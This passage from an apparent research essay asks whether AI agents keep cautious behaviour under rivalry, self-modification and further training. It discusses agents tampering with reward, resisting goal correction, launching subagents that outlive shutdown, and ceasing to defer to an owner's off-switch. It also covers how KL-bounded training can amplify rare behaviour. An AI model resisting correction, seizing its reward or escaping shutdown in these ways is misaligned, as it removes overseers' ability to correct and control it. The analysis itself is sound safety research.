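Restraint may also weaken when the opponent can respond. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. The models never chose accommodation or withdrawal, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. The two experiments used mostly different models and different rules, so they can't show that the opponent caused the difference. But they suggest that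 a model's advice on a single decision is a poor guide to how it would act in a long confrontation.

### Obeying and hesitating

Commanders need to predict how a weapon will behave in order to plan around it. If it attacks the wrong target, it may kill allies or widen a war that the government wanted to contain. In his memorandum, Trump therefore asks for systems that people can steer, monitor and correct, and that respect the chain of command. Rivalry gives armed forces little reason to abandon this kind of obedience.

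The table compares a weapon that acts within orders given in advance with one that waits for a fresh answer.

| Situation | Acts within earlier orders | Waits for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Working link, an hour to decide | Attacks if the orders allow it | Gets an answer in time |
| Jammed link, target already chosen | Completes the attack | Misses the target |
| Incoming missile, 20 seconds left | Fires if the orders allow it | May be destroyed |
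| Jammed link, tanks have scattered | Must interpret the orders | Misses the target |

In the second and third situations, the obedient weapon has a clear advantage over the hesitant one. In the last, obedience alone doesn't settle what to do, because the commander never considered the case. Kosoy's argument that people find it easier to make a decision than to specify one beforehand applies here too. The more the enemy improvises, the more often the weapon will face situations that its advance orders don't cover.

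A commander can add an order for such cases, like "if in doubt, don't attack". This may be acceptable for a cheap attack drone, because the army loses one drone and one opportunity. It is much harder to accept for a battery facing a missile, where holding fire could get the crew killed. Pressure against hesitation should therefore be strongest in air and missile defence, and weaker for attacks that can wait.

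Hesitation can also prevent accidents that obedience doesn't. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed their training, and a few more seconds of doubt would probably have saved two lives.

Obedience doesn't protect an AI's hesitation either. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack. Just Security attributes this restraint to the system's design and operating procedures, not to a lack of technical ability. If a rival's drones started winning because they didn't wait, a commander could remove the approval step, and an obedient drone would then attack without asking.

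## Would a cautious agent keep its caution as it learns or rewrites itself?

A capable agent has a good reason to keep its goal, but that reason doesn't protect its caution, because two agents can want the same thing while one plans for the worst case and the other goes by averages. In some situations, a pessimistic agent can even improve its own worst case by making its later self less pessimistic. A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't do this, because rewriting itself would be unprecedented, but that protection weakens once a mentor has set a precedent.

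### Why an agent would keep its goal

Suppose the delivery robot can edit its own program, and it considers changing its goal from delivering parcels to sitting still. Its later self would achieve the new goal perfectly and deliver nothing. That is a terrible result by the robot's current goal, so the robot keeps that goal. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to protect its goal in this way, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions pursue it too.

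Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, offered a proof that, under some common assumptions, agents won't choose to change their goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, then worked out when the argument holds and when it fails. In their model, an agent can replace its policy or its goal at every step, and how it uses this ability depends on how it values the future.

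A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by whatever goal it will have by then. For example, if such an agent plays chess through a text interface and a bug lets it reset its own goal, it chooses a goal that every possible situation satisfies. It then has no reason to win at chess. An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present goal, but predicts its later actions as if no edit could change them. It is indifferent to editing itself, so it may wreck its own program by accident.

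A "realistic" agent judges the future by its present goal and correctly predicts how an edited version of itself would act. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original goal. An edit that would lead to a worse action after some possible observation lowers the average value of the future, so an agent that is choosing well now won't make it. Designers don't need to punish self-editing, and the agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

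The proof assumes that the agent knows what each edit would do. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its inputs. For example, the chess program could keep its goal of earning reward but alter the chessboard program to report a win after every move.

Cohen and Hutter argue informally, without claiming to settle the matter, that pessimism discourages an agent from tampering with its reward. An agent may be unsure whether its reward is the number someone types at a keyboard or a measure of how satisfied its operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a reason to seize the keyboard, because it would learn which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its worst-case set expects that seizing the keyboard would dissatisfy the operators and bring little reward, so it leaves the keyboard alone.

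Other agents can also give an agent a reason to change its goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) mentions an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes others more willing to deal with it. Rivalry could instead give a cautious agent a reason to become less cautious. If other drivers know that the delivery robot always gives way at a narrow bridge, they can make it wait all morning. It might then deliver more parcels by changing itself so that it doesn't always give way.

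### The goal doesn't contain the caution

The pessimistic robot and the averaging robot at the lake have the same goal and choose differently only because their decision rules differ. An edit that replaced worst-case planning with averaging would leave the goal unchanged.

Some designs might encourage that edit. Everitt and colleagues describe the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal for an agent that rewrites its code only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility. In the lake example, averaging is worth 0.9 by the agent's own beliefs and pessimism only 0.8. If the designers had added pessimism as a separate rule, the agent would easily find a proof that it should delete the rule.

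The theorem about realistic agents doesn't close this gap, because those agents maximise an average, and the proof depends on a worse action tomorrow lowering today's average. Worst cases don't add up over time in this way, because the model that is worst for the whole plan may differ from the one that is worst after the next observation. A plan that looks best today can therefore look bad tomorrow, even if the agent has made no mistake.

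Everitt and colleagues point out a similar problem with exploration. Designers often make agents explore more than the agents would choose to, for instance by adding random actions. If exploring lowers the agent's expected reward, a realistic agent may rewrite itself into one that doesn't explore. An agent that is still learning what its goal should be may also rewrite itself to stop learning.

An agent that can edit itself could also remove the random mentor sessions in Ebtekar and Cohen's design if it counts them as lost reward. Plaut and colleagues' agent is safer in this respect, because it doesn't use rewards and would edit its own program only if its mentor had done something similar before.

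### A plan that the agent abandons

Economists study worst-case planning with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins. If not, the agent learns this and must bet on red or black.

Before the draw, a worst-case planner intends to bet on black. This plan wins with any yellow or black ball, so its chance of winning is 2/3 whatever the proportion of yellow to black. A plan to bet on red wins with any yellow or red ball, and its chance could be as low as 1/3 because there may be no yellow balls.

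Then the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. In the worst case for a bet on red, all 60 unknown balls are black and the bet has a 1/3 chance of winning, while in the worst case for a bet on black, none of them are and the bet can't win. The agent therefore switches to red. It is dynamically inconsistent, since it no longer wants to carry out the plan it made.

Cohen and Hutter don't discuss this urn, but we can work out how an agent using their planning rule would act without a mentor. Suppose the agent gives 50% weight to each of two models, one with no black balls and one with 60. At a β of 95%, both are in the worst-case set. "Not yellow" has a probability of 1/3 under the first model and is certain under the second, so learning it moves the weights to 25% and 75%. Neither model has 95% of the weight alone, so both stay in the set. Because the rule makes a new plan at every step,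 the agent plans to bet on black but then bets on red. At a β between 50% and 75%, it would keep to its plan, because only the model with 60 black balls would be in the set after the news.

The plan guaranteed a 2/3 chance of winning, but the agent's actual behaviour guarantees only 1/3. An agent that foresaw the switch would have a reason to prevent it, for example by handing the bet to a simple program that always chooses black.

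It could also make its later self less pessimistic. If the agent starts with 51% of its belief on the model with 60 black balls, an averaging agent with the same beliefs would put the chance of black at 50.5% after hearing "not yellow" and would bet on black. By its own worst-case standard, the pessimist gains by becoming that averaging agent before the draw, because its guaranteed chance of winning rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

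Cohen and Hutter's agent values each plan as if it will follow the plan to the end, although it will make a new one at the next step. In this it resembles the "ignorant" agent of Everitt and colleagues. A more capable agent that modelled its own program would predict that it will change plans, so it might be more likely to remove its own pessimism.

The switch could affect help-seeking too. In the robot's case, betting on black could stand for calling the fisherman, and betting on red for taking a familiar track. The robot may leave the depot planning to call him, then hear some news on the way and prefer the track.

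### What it costs to keep the plan

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) explains why the switch is so hard to avoid. Suppose a yellow ball pays nothing instead of winning. The best worst-case plan is then to bet on red, which guarantees a 1/3 chance of winning, while black guarantees nothing. So the agent should plan to bet on black if yellow wins and on red if it doesn't. But once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it faces the same choices in both versions. If it considers only what can still happen, it must bet on the same colour in both, which breaks its plan in one of them.

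An agent can avoid this by starting with a broader set of beliefs. Epstein and Schneider (2002) proved in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* that a worst-case planner that updates each model by Bayes' rule is dynamically consistent if its set of beliefs is "rectangular", meaning the set includes every combination of a belief about the next piece of news with a belief about what follows it, even if the two come from different models.

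In the urn, one model makes "not yellow" certain, and the other makes red certain after "not yellow". Combining them gives a model in which the ball is always red. The agent knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are red, but a rectangular set has to include this model. The worst case for planning black falls to 0, so the agent plans red from the start and sticks to it. It is now consistent, but its guaranteed chance of winning is still only 1/3.

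Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback and conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings, including this one, and natural in others. It suits an agent that is uncertain about one step at a time. For example, the agent might know only that the chance of a quantity going up next is always between 40% and 60%.

Whether a set of beliefs is rectangular also depends on the order in which the agent learns things. If the agent first learned whether the ball was red, the original beliefs about the urn would already be rectangular and the enlarged set would not. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) warns that the term "rectangular" can mislead for this reason. An experimenter can fix the order, but the right set is harder to specify in advance for a robot that decides for itself whether to check the ice or the weather first.

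Hanany and Klibanoff propose that the agent keep its original beliefs and commit to its first plan. After each piece of news, it updates only some of its models, choosing them so that the plan remains its best option. This choice depends on the plan and on the options the agent had, so it has to remember both.

This can make the agent's beliefs look strange. The urn has 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow. In one variation, the agent can also choose a hedge that pays 19/36 of the prize after the news that the ball is not yellow, whether it is black or red. To keep its plans after that news, the agent must act as if the chance of black is at least 19/36 if yellow would have paid nothing, but at most 17/36 if yellow would have won, even though the urn and the news are the same in both cases.

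Commitment can also prevent an agent from using what it learns. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) cites an earlier result by the same authors that in some problems the best worst-case rule is to ignore new information altogether. Ignoring it might be tolerable for one bet, but would seriously handicap a robot that has to learn about ice.

Infra-Bayesian updating, the method that Aryal and colleagues use, handles the same problem by having the agent record, for each model, the reward it would have expected if it had observed something different. The agent then adds this to the reward it can still get. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel set out the theory in a sequence of posts, according to the podcast AXRP (2021).

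In the urn, yellow had a 2/3 chance under the model with no black balls, so the agent credits itself with 2/3 under that model. Betting on black adds nothing, for a total of 2/3, while betting on red adds 1/3, for a total of 1. Under the model with 60 black balls, yellow was impossible, so the credit is 0 and the totals are 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red. The worst total is therefore 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red, so the agent bets on black, as it planned. If yellow pays nothing, there is no credit under either model, and the same calculation leads the agent to bet on red, again as planned.

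The table compares these methods when yellow wins. The last column includes only what the agent can still win after it hears "not yellow".

| Method | Plan | Actual bet | Guaranteed chance before the draw | Worst case when betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plan at every step | Black | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Rectangular set | Red | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Commitment to the first plan | Black | Black | 2/3 | 0 |
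| Infra-Bayesian updating | Black | Black | 2/3 | 0 |

The methods that keep the better plan require the agent to make a bet that may have no chance of winning by the time the agent makes it. This is sensible if the agent cares about its prospects as a whole, but it is a problem for safety because Cohen and Hutter's safety proof relies on the agent rejecting, at the moment it acts, any plan with a worst case of zero. An agent that bets on black here accepts such a plan, so it would need a different proof. A rectangular set keeps the agent cautious at every step, but the agent can give up half its guaranteed chance of winning, which a less cautious rival wouldn't have to do.

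### Why a first rewrite looks worthless

Cohen and Hutter's agent has some protection against rewriting itself, even if the urn example might favor doing so. They use their safety theorem to prove a result called "Change is useless". If β is high enough for the worst-case set to include a model in which reward stops after an unprecedented event, causing that event can't help the agent get anything it wants.

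An agent's first edit to its own program is an unprecedented event if its record of actions and observations would reveal the edit. Binding its later self might raise the robot's chance of winning in the urn, but in one model the edit ends all reward. The robot therefore leaves its program alone or asks the mentor. Nobody has to list the ways it could lose its caution, because lowering its own β below 99% would be unprecedented the first time, and so would deleting the code that makes it call the fisherman.

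The same reasoning helps with a problem that goal preservation makes worse. Everitt and colleagues warn that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong goal and later try to correct it, the agent will resist. But a sufficiently pessimistic agent's own worst-case estimate gives it nothing to gain from resisting for the first time. Letting the engineers in might also be unprecedented. Every option could then be worth zero, and the robot would leave the decision to its mentor.

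All this depends on β being as high as the safety theorem requires. In the urn example, β was only 95%, and the agent had two models, neither of which predicted that a rewrite would end all reward. A designer who lowers β to make the robot more competitive also weakens the protection against self-editing.

A precedent also weakens this protection. Suppose the mentor has the robot install a routine update to its own software. There is then a precedent for the event "the robot changes its program", but still none for "the robot changes the part of its program that makes it wait". The second event takes longer to describe, so protecting against it requires an even higher β. Engineers can avoid the problem by installing updates themselves.

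Some rewrites wouldn't show up in the robot's record. For example, the robot might run the same installer every month, and this month someone has put a different planning program in the file. The action and everything the robot sees are familiar, so the theorem gives no protection. The mathematics also assumes that the agent follows its rule at every step, so it shows that a first rewrite has no worst-case value to the agent, but not what would happen after one.

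### Successors

An agent can also lose its caution by building another agent and leaving the work to it. Everitt, Lea and Hutter discuss agents that create "subagents", such as copies running on other machines. If someone shuts down the original, the shutdown command may not reach the copies, and they may make further copies of their own.

The first time the robot starts another planning program is an unprecedented event, so a very pessimistic robot would leave it to the mentor. But ordinary software routinely starts other programs. Once the mentor has had the robot launch a route finder and a weather service, what makes launching a planner new is more complicated to describe, and the required β rises again.

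A copy with the same program and record would be as cautious as the original, and one with an empty record would be more cautious because it would have no precedents to rely on. The danger comes from simpler helpers with no caution built in, like the program that always bets on black. A pessimist may prefer such a helper because it will carry out the original plan without making a new one.

The safety theorem gives weaker protection against what a successor does than against what the agent does. Suppose the event is "a robot from this depot drives onto the ice", and the successor does it. The original agent first learns of this from an observation, by which time no action can prevent it. In the reward-stops model every action is then worth zero, so the original calls the fisherman. This satisfies the theorem even though the successor is already on the ice.

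The original robot has some reason to prevent this. If its model predicts that the successor will drive onto the ice, the loss of all later reward counts against launching it. But the expected loss depends on how likely the accident is and how soon it would happen. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing all reward after 500 steps lowers a plan's value by less than 1%, while driving onto the ice immediately would lower it to zero. A pessimistic robot may therefore refuse to take a risk itself but accept a successor that takes the same risk much later.

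### Does learning wear deference away?

An agent that asks for help in order to learn has less reason to ask as it learns. The off-switch game, a 2016 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows why an agent might defer to a person and why it might later stop.

In the game, a robot has a plan but is unsure whether its owner would want it. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the owner decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the plan is worth 4 to the owner if he wants it and −6 if he doesn't, and the robot is 70% sure that he does. Going ahead is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 2.8 on average, because the owner will allow the plan only if he wants it. So a robot whose only aim is to do what the owner wants does best by letting him decide.

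After more experience, the robot may be 99% sure. Going ahead is then worth 3.90 and waiting 3.96, so the robot will go ahead if delay reduces the value of waiting by more than 0.06. If the owner also makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, waiting is worth only 3.56. The robot then does better by ignoring him whenever it is more than about 93% sure.

Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Once the robot has learned all it can from its owner, his decision gives it no new information, so it has no reason to let him overrule it. It may still be unsure what he wants, but it expects to handle that uncertainty at least as well as he would. If it has learned the wrong thing, this is when he most needs the switch.

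If the truth was among the possibilities the robot considered, it is fair to reply that a robot which knows what its owner wants no longer needs the switch. But suppose the owner objects to the robot crossing the lake because it frightens the skaters, and none of the robot's hypotheses involves skaters. The robot may treat his objections as mistakes, conclude that he is unreliable, and become more confident that he wants it to cross. This is the same failure as with the warm drain, except that the missing hypothesis concerns the owner's wishes.

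Another reply is to give the robot a wide range of hypotheses and let it assume that people's wishes change. If they change often enough that the robot can never be more than 90% sure what people want, it will keep deferring to the owner who is wrong 10% of the time. This might work, but the robot would never become self-sufficient, so its owner would have to keep answering its questions.

Designers could also try to make the robot defer whether or not it expects to benefit. Everitt, Lea and Hutter call the broader aim corrigibility, meaning that an agent cooperates when people try to fix a mistake in its design. Such a rule avoids the problem of fading uncertainty, but goal preservation doesn't protect a rule that the robot doesn't expect to benefit from. The rule would need some other safeguard, such as the pessimist's reluctance to edit itself.

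Cohen and Hutter's agent also defers less as it learns, but its caution about unprecedented events doesn't depend on what it expects the mentor to teach it. Ordinary experience isn't evidence against the reward-stops model, so the robot could drive round the lake for forty years without becoming any more willing to be the first to cross. If it finds that every option has a worst case of zero, it still calls the fisherman, however rarely it has needed him.

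Precedents can weaken this caution, because nothing in the design restores a restriction once the mentor has removed it. If the fisherman takes the robot across the ice once in an emergency, knowing it is risky, the robot will be freer to cross from then on, even if he was only lucky.

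## Does caution survive further training?

Even an agent that would never modify itself can lose its caution if engineers retrain it and reward it for delivering faster.

Developers train most language models in a similar way. They first train a model to predict human text, which teaches it to imitate the people who wrote the text. They then use reinforcement learning to make it better at particular jobs. This second stage could remove any caution the model picked up from people in the first.

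### Staying close to the old model

Developers often penalise a model for drifting away from the version that entered the second stage, called the base model. They usually measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = sum over all actions *a* of new(a) × ln(new(a) / base(a)).

Here new(a) and base(a) are the probabilities that the two versions give to action *a*, and KL is measured in nats. Training maximises the average reward minus λ × KL, where λ is the penalty per nat.

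Suppose at the shore, the base robot calls the fisherman 99% of the time and crosses without calling 1% of the time. The new reward gives 1 for crossing and 0.8 for calling, because a call takes time. A robot that always crossed would have drifted from the base robot by ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats. One that crossed half the time would have drifted by 1.6 nats.

The best policy under this penalty multiplies each action's base probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. The retrained robot crosses without calling about 7% of the time when λ is 0.1, 36% when it is 0.05, and more than 99% when it is 0.02. A developer who chooses λ based on delivery times could therefore remove the habit of calling without noticing.

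The penalty is strongest against things the base model never does. If the base robot's chance of crossing were exactly zero, any chance of crossing after further training would make the KL infinite, and no reward could make up for that. Some other measures of drift lack this property. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that if developers limit the total variation distance instead, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, even if the base model is perfectly trustworthy.

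But KL has a weakness over long jobs. If the base model would follow a whole course of behaviour with probability *p*, the new model can follow it every time with a total KL divergence from the base model of only ln(1/p) nats, however long the job lasts. Ten nats are enough for the new model to always do something the base model does once in about 22,000 attempts.

### What an imitator can't rule out

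A KL penalty protects against an action only if the base model gives that action a probability at or near zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that a good imitator can't assign such low probabilities in new situations, even to actions its demonstrator would never take.

Suppose the robot learned by watching the fisherman. It holds many hypotheses about how he chooses, each a short program, and gives longer programs less weight. Any hypothesis that fits everything he has done so far has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, then predicts that he will do whatever maximises the robot's reward. The twin needs some extra code to recognise the event, calculate the reward and search for a good plan. But nothing the robot has seen can count against the twin, because the event hasn't happened yet.

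Each extra bit of code halves the twin's weight. If the extra code takes 100 bits, the robot gives the twins together at least about 2^-100 of its belief. That share is tiny, but after the event the retrained robot can behave as the twins predict using only about 69 nats in total for the rest of its life, or about 0.00007 nats per step over a million steps.

The reward-stops model in the pessimistic agent's safety proof keeps the agent away from new events. The twin works in much the same way but has the opposite effect, leaving the retrained robot free to act recklessly.

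More demonstrations barely help. They use up the simplest new events, so the twins need longer code to describe the remaining ones. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this extra length grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. To illustrate, they suggest comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest one in your second month of life.

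The theorem shows that a policy with nearly the highest possible reward exists within a fairly small KL budget. This is dangerous only if such a policy is bad, for example because the surest way to earn maximum reward is to take control of the reward signal, and if the agent is clever enough to find it. The theorem also assumes an ideal imitator that considers every possible program, which no real model does. Cohen and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment.

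### The teacher who stopped talking

Mixtral, an open language model, played both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. Reinforcement learning changed only the teacher. After each student reply, another program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

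The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, as developers commonly do. They had trouble finding a suitable size for it, because the agent either learned nothing or found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty hardly mattered. So they gave the agent a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

The trained teachers largely stopped talking. When the teacher says nothing, the student tends to say nothing back, and an empty reply counts as neutral and scores 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget early to establish this pattern, and continuing it took very little more. With a budget of 20 nats, it also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation.

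A budget of 10 nats should allow only behaviour that the base model shows at least once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers keep answering a shy student with silence even that often. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the base model but moved more than 10 nats from the people the model imitates. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and chose the base model over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

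When conversations were longer but the total budget didn't change, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. A developer who looks only at the average drift per token could therefore miss a large change in behaviour over a long job.

This early result comes from six trained agents and an old model, with a seventh agent discarded because it had learned too little. It supports the claim that training can amplify simple behaviour that people rarely show. It doesn't test whether high-reward plans are simple enough for an agent to follow while staying close to the imitator, which the theorem also requires, and the experiment didn't involve any danger. The agent became passive, so the result doesn't show that training makes agents bolder either. But it shows that a model can stay close to an imitator by this measure and still behave very differently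 from the people it learned from.

### An imitator that asks about the rest

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to change the base model. They use the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses assigns to it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks for help.

Suppose the robot reaches the lake on the first morning after a thaw and has three hypotheses about the fisherman.

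| Hypothesis | Weight | Crosses | Takes the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 50% |

An ordinary imitator averages the hypotheses and crosses 11% of the time. Later training could make it cross every time with a change of only 2.2 nats. The pessimistic imitator keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all heavier ones. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns to it. If α is 0.2, it keeps A and B but drops C. It then never crosses, takes the road 80% of the time and calls the fisherman 20% of the time.

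The guarantee then carries over to the fisherman himself, provided the true description of him is among the hypotheses that the imitator keeps. In that case, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than he does. Lowering the base probabilities can only increase the KL divergence, so a robot within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 10 nats of the fisherman, and it will never cross if he never would.

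To have a 99% chance that the true description always stays in the set, α must be below 1% of that description's starting weight. If C might be the truth and started at 10%, α must be below 0.001. The imitator then keeps C too, and it takes the road only half the time and asks for help the other half. It asks less often as it learns, because the sum of the cubes of its chances of asking, over all steps, is finite. If that sum were 1,000, the chance of asking could exceed 10% on at most a million steps.

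The guarantee is much weaker for things the fisherman does occasionally, so a designer can exclude only what the demonstrator never does. If the fisherman crosses on such mornings once in a thousand times, a robot with a budget of 7 nats can cross every time.

Later training could also discourage the robot from asking. The robot may be unable to stay within its budget without asking, so the designer has to decide how much reward a run gets when the robot hands over. Cohen and colleagues mention giving such a run zero reward, which would encourage the robot to act whenever its budget allows, though it still couldn't do anything that the imitator rules out.

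Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the remedy, because how to approximate the pessimistic imitator on a real computer is still an open question. One possibility is to train several models and treat them as the plausible hypotheses. But if all of them missed the same possibility, their agreement would mean little. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this approach where a catastrophe is possible, unless someone has a strong argument that the models cover every possibility that matters.

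### Unlearning "I don't know"

Experiments on ordinary language models mostly test whether a model declines to answer, not whether it declines to act. Many developers now train models with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer to a maths or coding problem and gives a reward only if it is right. This favours guessing over saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that most tests also favour guessing, but a training reward changes the model directly.

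For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 questions that models shouldn't answer outright. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. To see how each stage of training affects abstention, they tested the copies of Tülu 3 that its makers had published after each stage. Training on example answers and then on people's preferences mostly made the model better at abstaining. The last stage, which used verifiable rewards, made it worse.

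In the same study, two models tuned for long reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions they came from. This compares whole training recipes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. Giving one of them more room to reason made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention didn't improve and sometimes got worse.

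Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of the reward more directly. They trained four small models on competition maths problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards.

They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems made unanswerable, for instance by removing a necessary number, and rewarded the model for declining to answer those. The table shows the results of standard training first and the 10% mix second.

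| Model | Declines unanswerable maths | Declines unanswerable factual questions | Correct on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

Three of the four models learned to decline most unanswerable problems with a modest loss of accuracy. The smallest needed a 30% mix before it learned much. On harder competition problems, the 10% mix reduced accuracy more, by up to 10 percentage points.

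The improvement on factual questions is encouraging because the training contained only maths. But Shi and colleagues scored the models only on unanswerable factual questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%.

### How much to pay for declining

The reward in this experiment is 1 for a right answer and 1 for declining an unanswerable problem. Suppose a model assigns probability *q* to a problem being unanswerable, and would get it right with probability *a* if it is answerable. The expected reward is *q* for declining and (1 − *q*) × *a* for answering. In standard training *q* is always zero, so declining is never rewarded. In the mixed training, a model should decline once *q* is above about 41% if *a* is 70%, but once *q* is above about 5% on a very hard problem where *a* is only 5%. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of problem would then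 decline every very hard problem, including the answerable ones. This might explain part of the lost accuracy on competition problems.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) used a more detailed reward. Declining an unanswerable question earns 0.3, and correctly explaining what is missing earns another 0.7. Declining an answerable question brings a penalty of 1. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on worked examples, then trained it with this reward on questions of which about 30% were unanswerable.

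| Training | Declines unanswerable | Declines answerable | Correct on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Worked examples only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Full method | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Full method, no penalty for needless declining | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

The full method also trained the model to identify what was missing. It declined and gave the right reason on 55% of unanswerable questions, up from less than 1%. Such a response is closer to help-seeking than a bare refusal, because the user learns what to supply.

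In the last row, the model trained without unanswerable questions gets about ten percentage points more of the answerable ones right, so a developer who counts only right answers would be tempted to prefer it. It gets more right because it hardly ever declines. When the model trained with the full method does answer, it is right 72% of the time, compared with about 68% for the other model.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, found that rewarding abstention can also backfire. They trained small models on questions about who held a job or was married to someone at a given time, some of them unanswerable. Correctly saying "no answer" earned a reward of 1, and a perfect answer to an answerable question earned 2. On the easier set of questions, reinforcement learning made the model decline correctly more often than training on examples alone did, but on the harder set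 the model guessed more.

The model also almost entirely stopped abstaining outside the field it was trained in. Before training, it declined 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. It declined 11 after training on the easier set and 1 after training on the harder set. The model wasn't careful before training either, since it also declined 1,047 questions that did have answers. The loss can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning, because the model was first trained on worked examples. But the result shows that rewarding a model for abstaining in one field doesn't ensure that it will abstain in another.

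Zhou and colleagues used only a small KL penalty. At 0.01 per nat, the penalty for ten nats of drift was 0.1, much less than the reward for a right answer. It also compared the new model with the old one only on the training questions, so it didn't penalize drift on SQuAD. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is about a stricter limit, which holds whatever the agent observes.

The share of unanswerable questions also mattered. At 12.4%, the model rarely abstained, while at 50% it always did. Suppose a model that always answers earns an average reward of 0.8 on answerable questions. At 12.4%, it earns about 0.70 per question overall, while a model that always abstains earns 0.12. At 50%, always answering earns 0.40 and always abstaining earns 0.50. Unless the model learns to tell the two kinds of question apart, changing the share of unanswerable ones can switch it from mostly answering to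 always abstaining.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied how rewards determine whether a model ends up answering or abstaining. In one test, a small model could either answer a school maths problem or say "I don't know" for a guaranteed reward. It started out answering about 70% of problems correctly. If the reward for a correct answer is 1, the paper's simplest rule predicts that the model will keep answering when the reward for "I don't know" is below 0.70, and will end up abstaining on nearly all problems when it is above 0.70.

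In their other tests, the honest response was the risky one. A model judging a computer program always earned a reward for calling it correct. It could instead call the program buggy and give an input on which it failed, which earned a larger reward only if a checker confirmed the failure. The reward for caution can be too low or too high. If a confirmed bug earned too little, the model learned to call buggy programs correct. When finding bugs earned on average three times as much as calling programs correct, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

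Developers have other ways to reward caution. *KARL (2026)* describes a three-level reward that treats abstaining separately from right and wrong answers. It also describes MASH, which trains a model to search for information when it is unsure, then counts an attempt to search as abstaining when the model is in use. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models had usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept going. They rewarded models for correct behaviour and penalised reasoning beyond that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, so the more cautious models were also cheaper to run.

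### Training or reward?

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that rewarding final outcomes makes models less likely to decline to answer unless declining is also rewarded. The experiments largely support this. The same kind of reinforcement learning that lowered abstention in Shi and colleagues' models raised it once a tenth of the problems rewarded declining. So further training doesn't by itself destroy abstention.

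The training examples matter as well as the reward. Kirichenko and colleagues found one exception to Tülu 3's early progress. During training on example answers, which involves no reward, the model became much worse at abstaining when a question lacked necessary context. They suspect that the examples contained too few such questions. If they're right, a model can also lose a habit because its new examples seldom show it.

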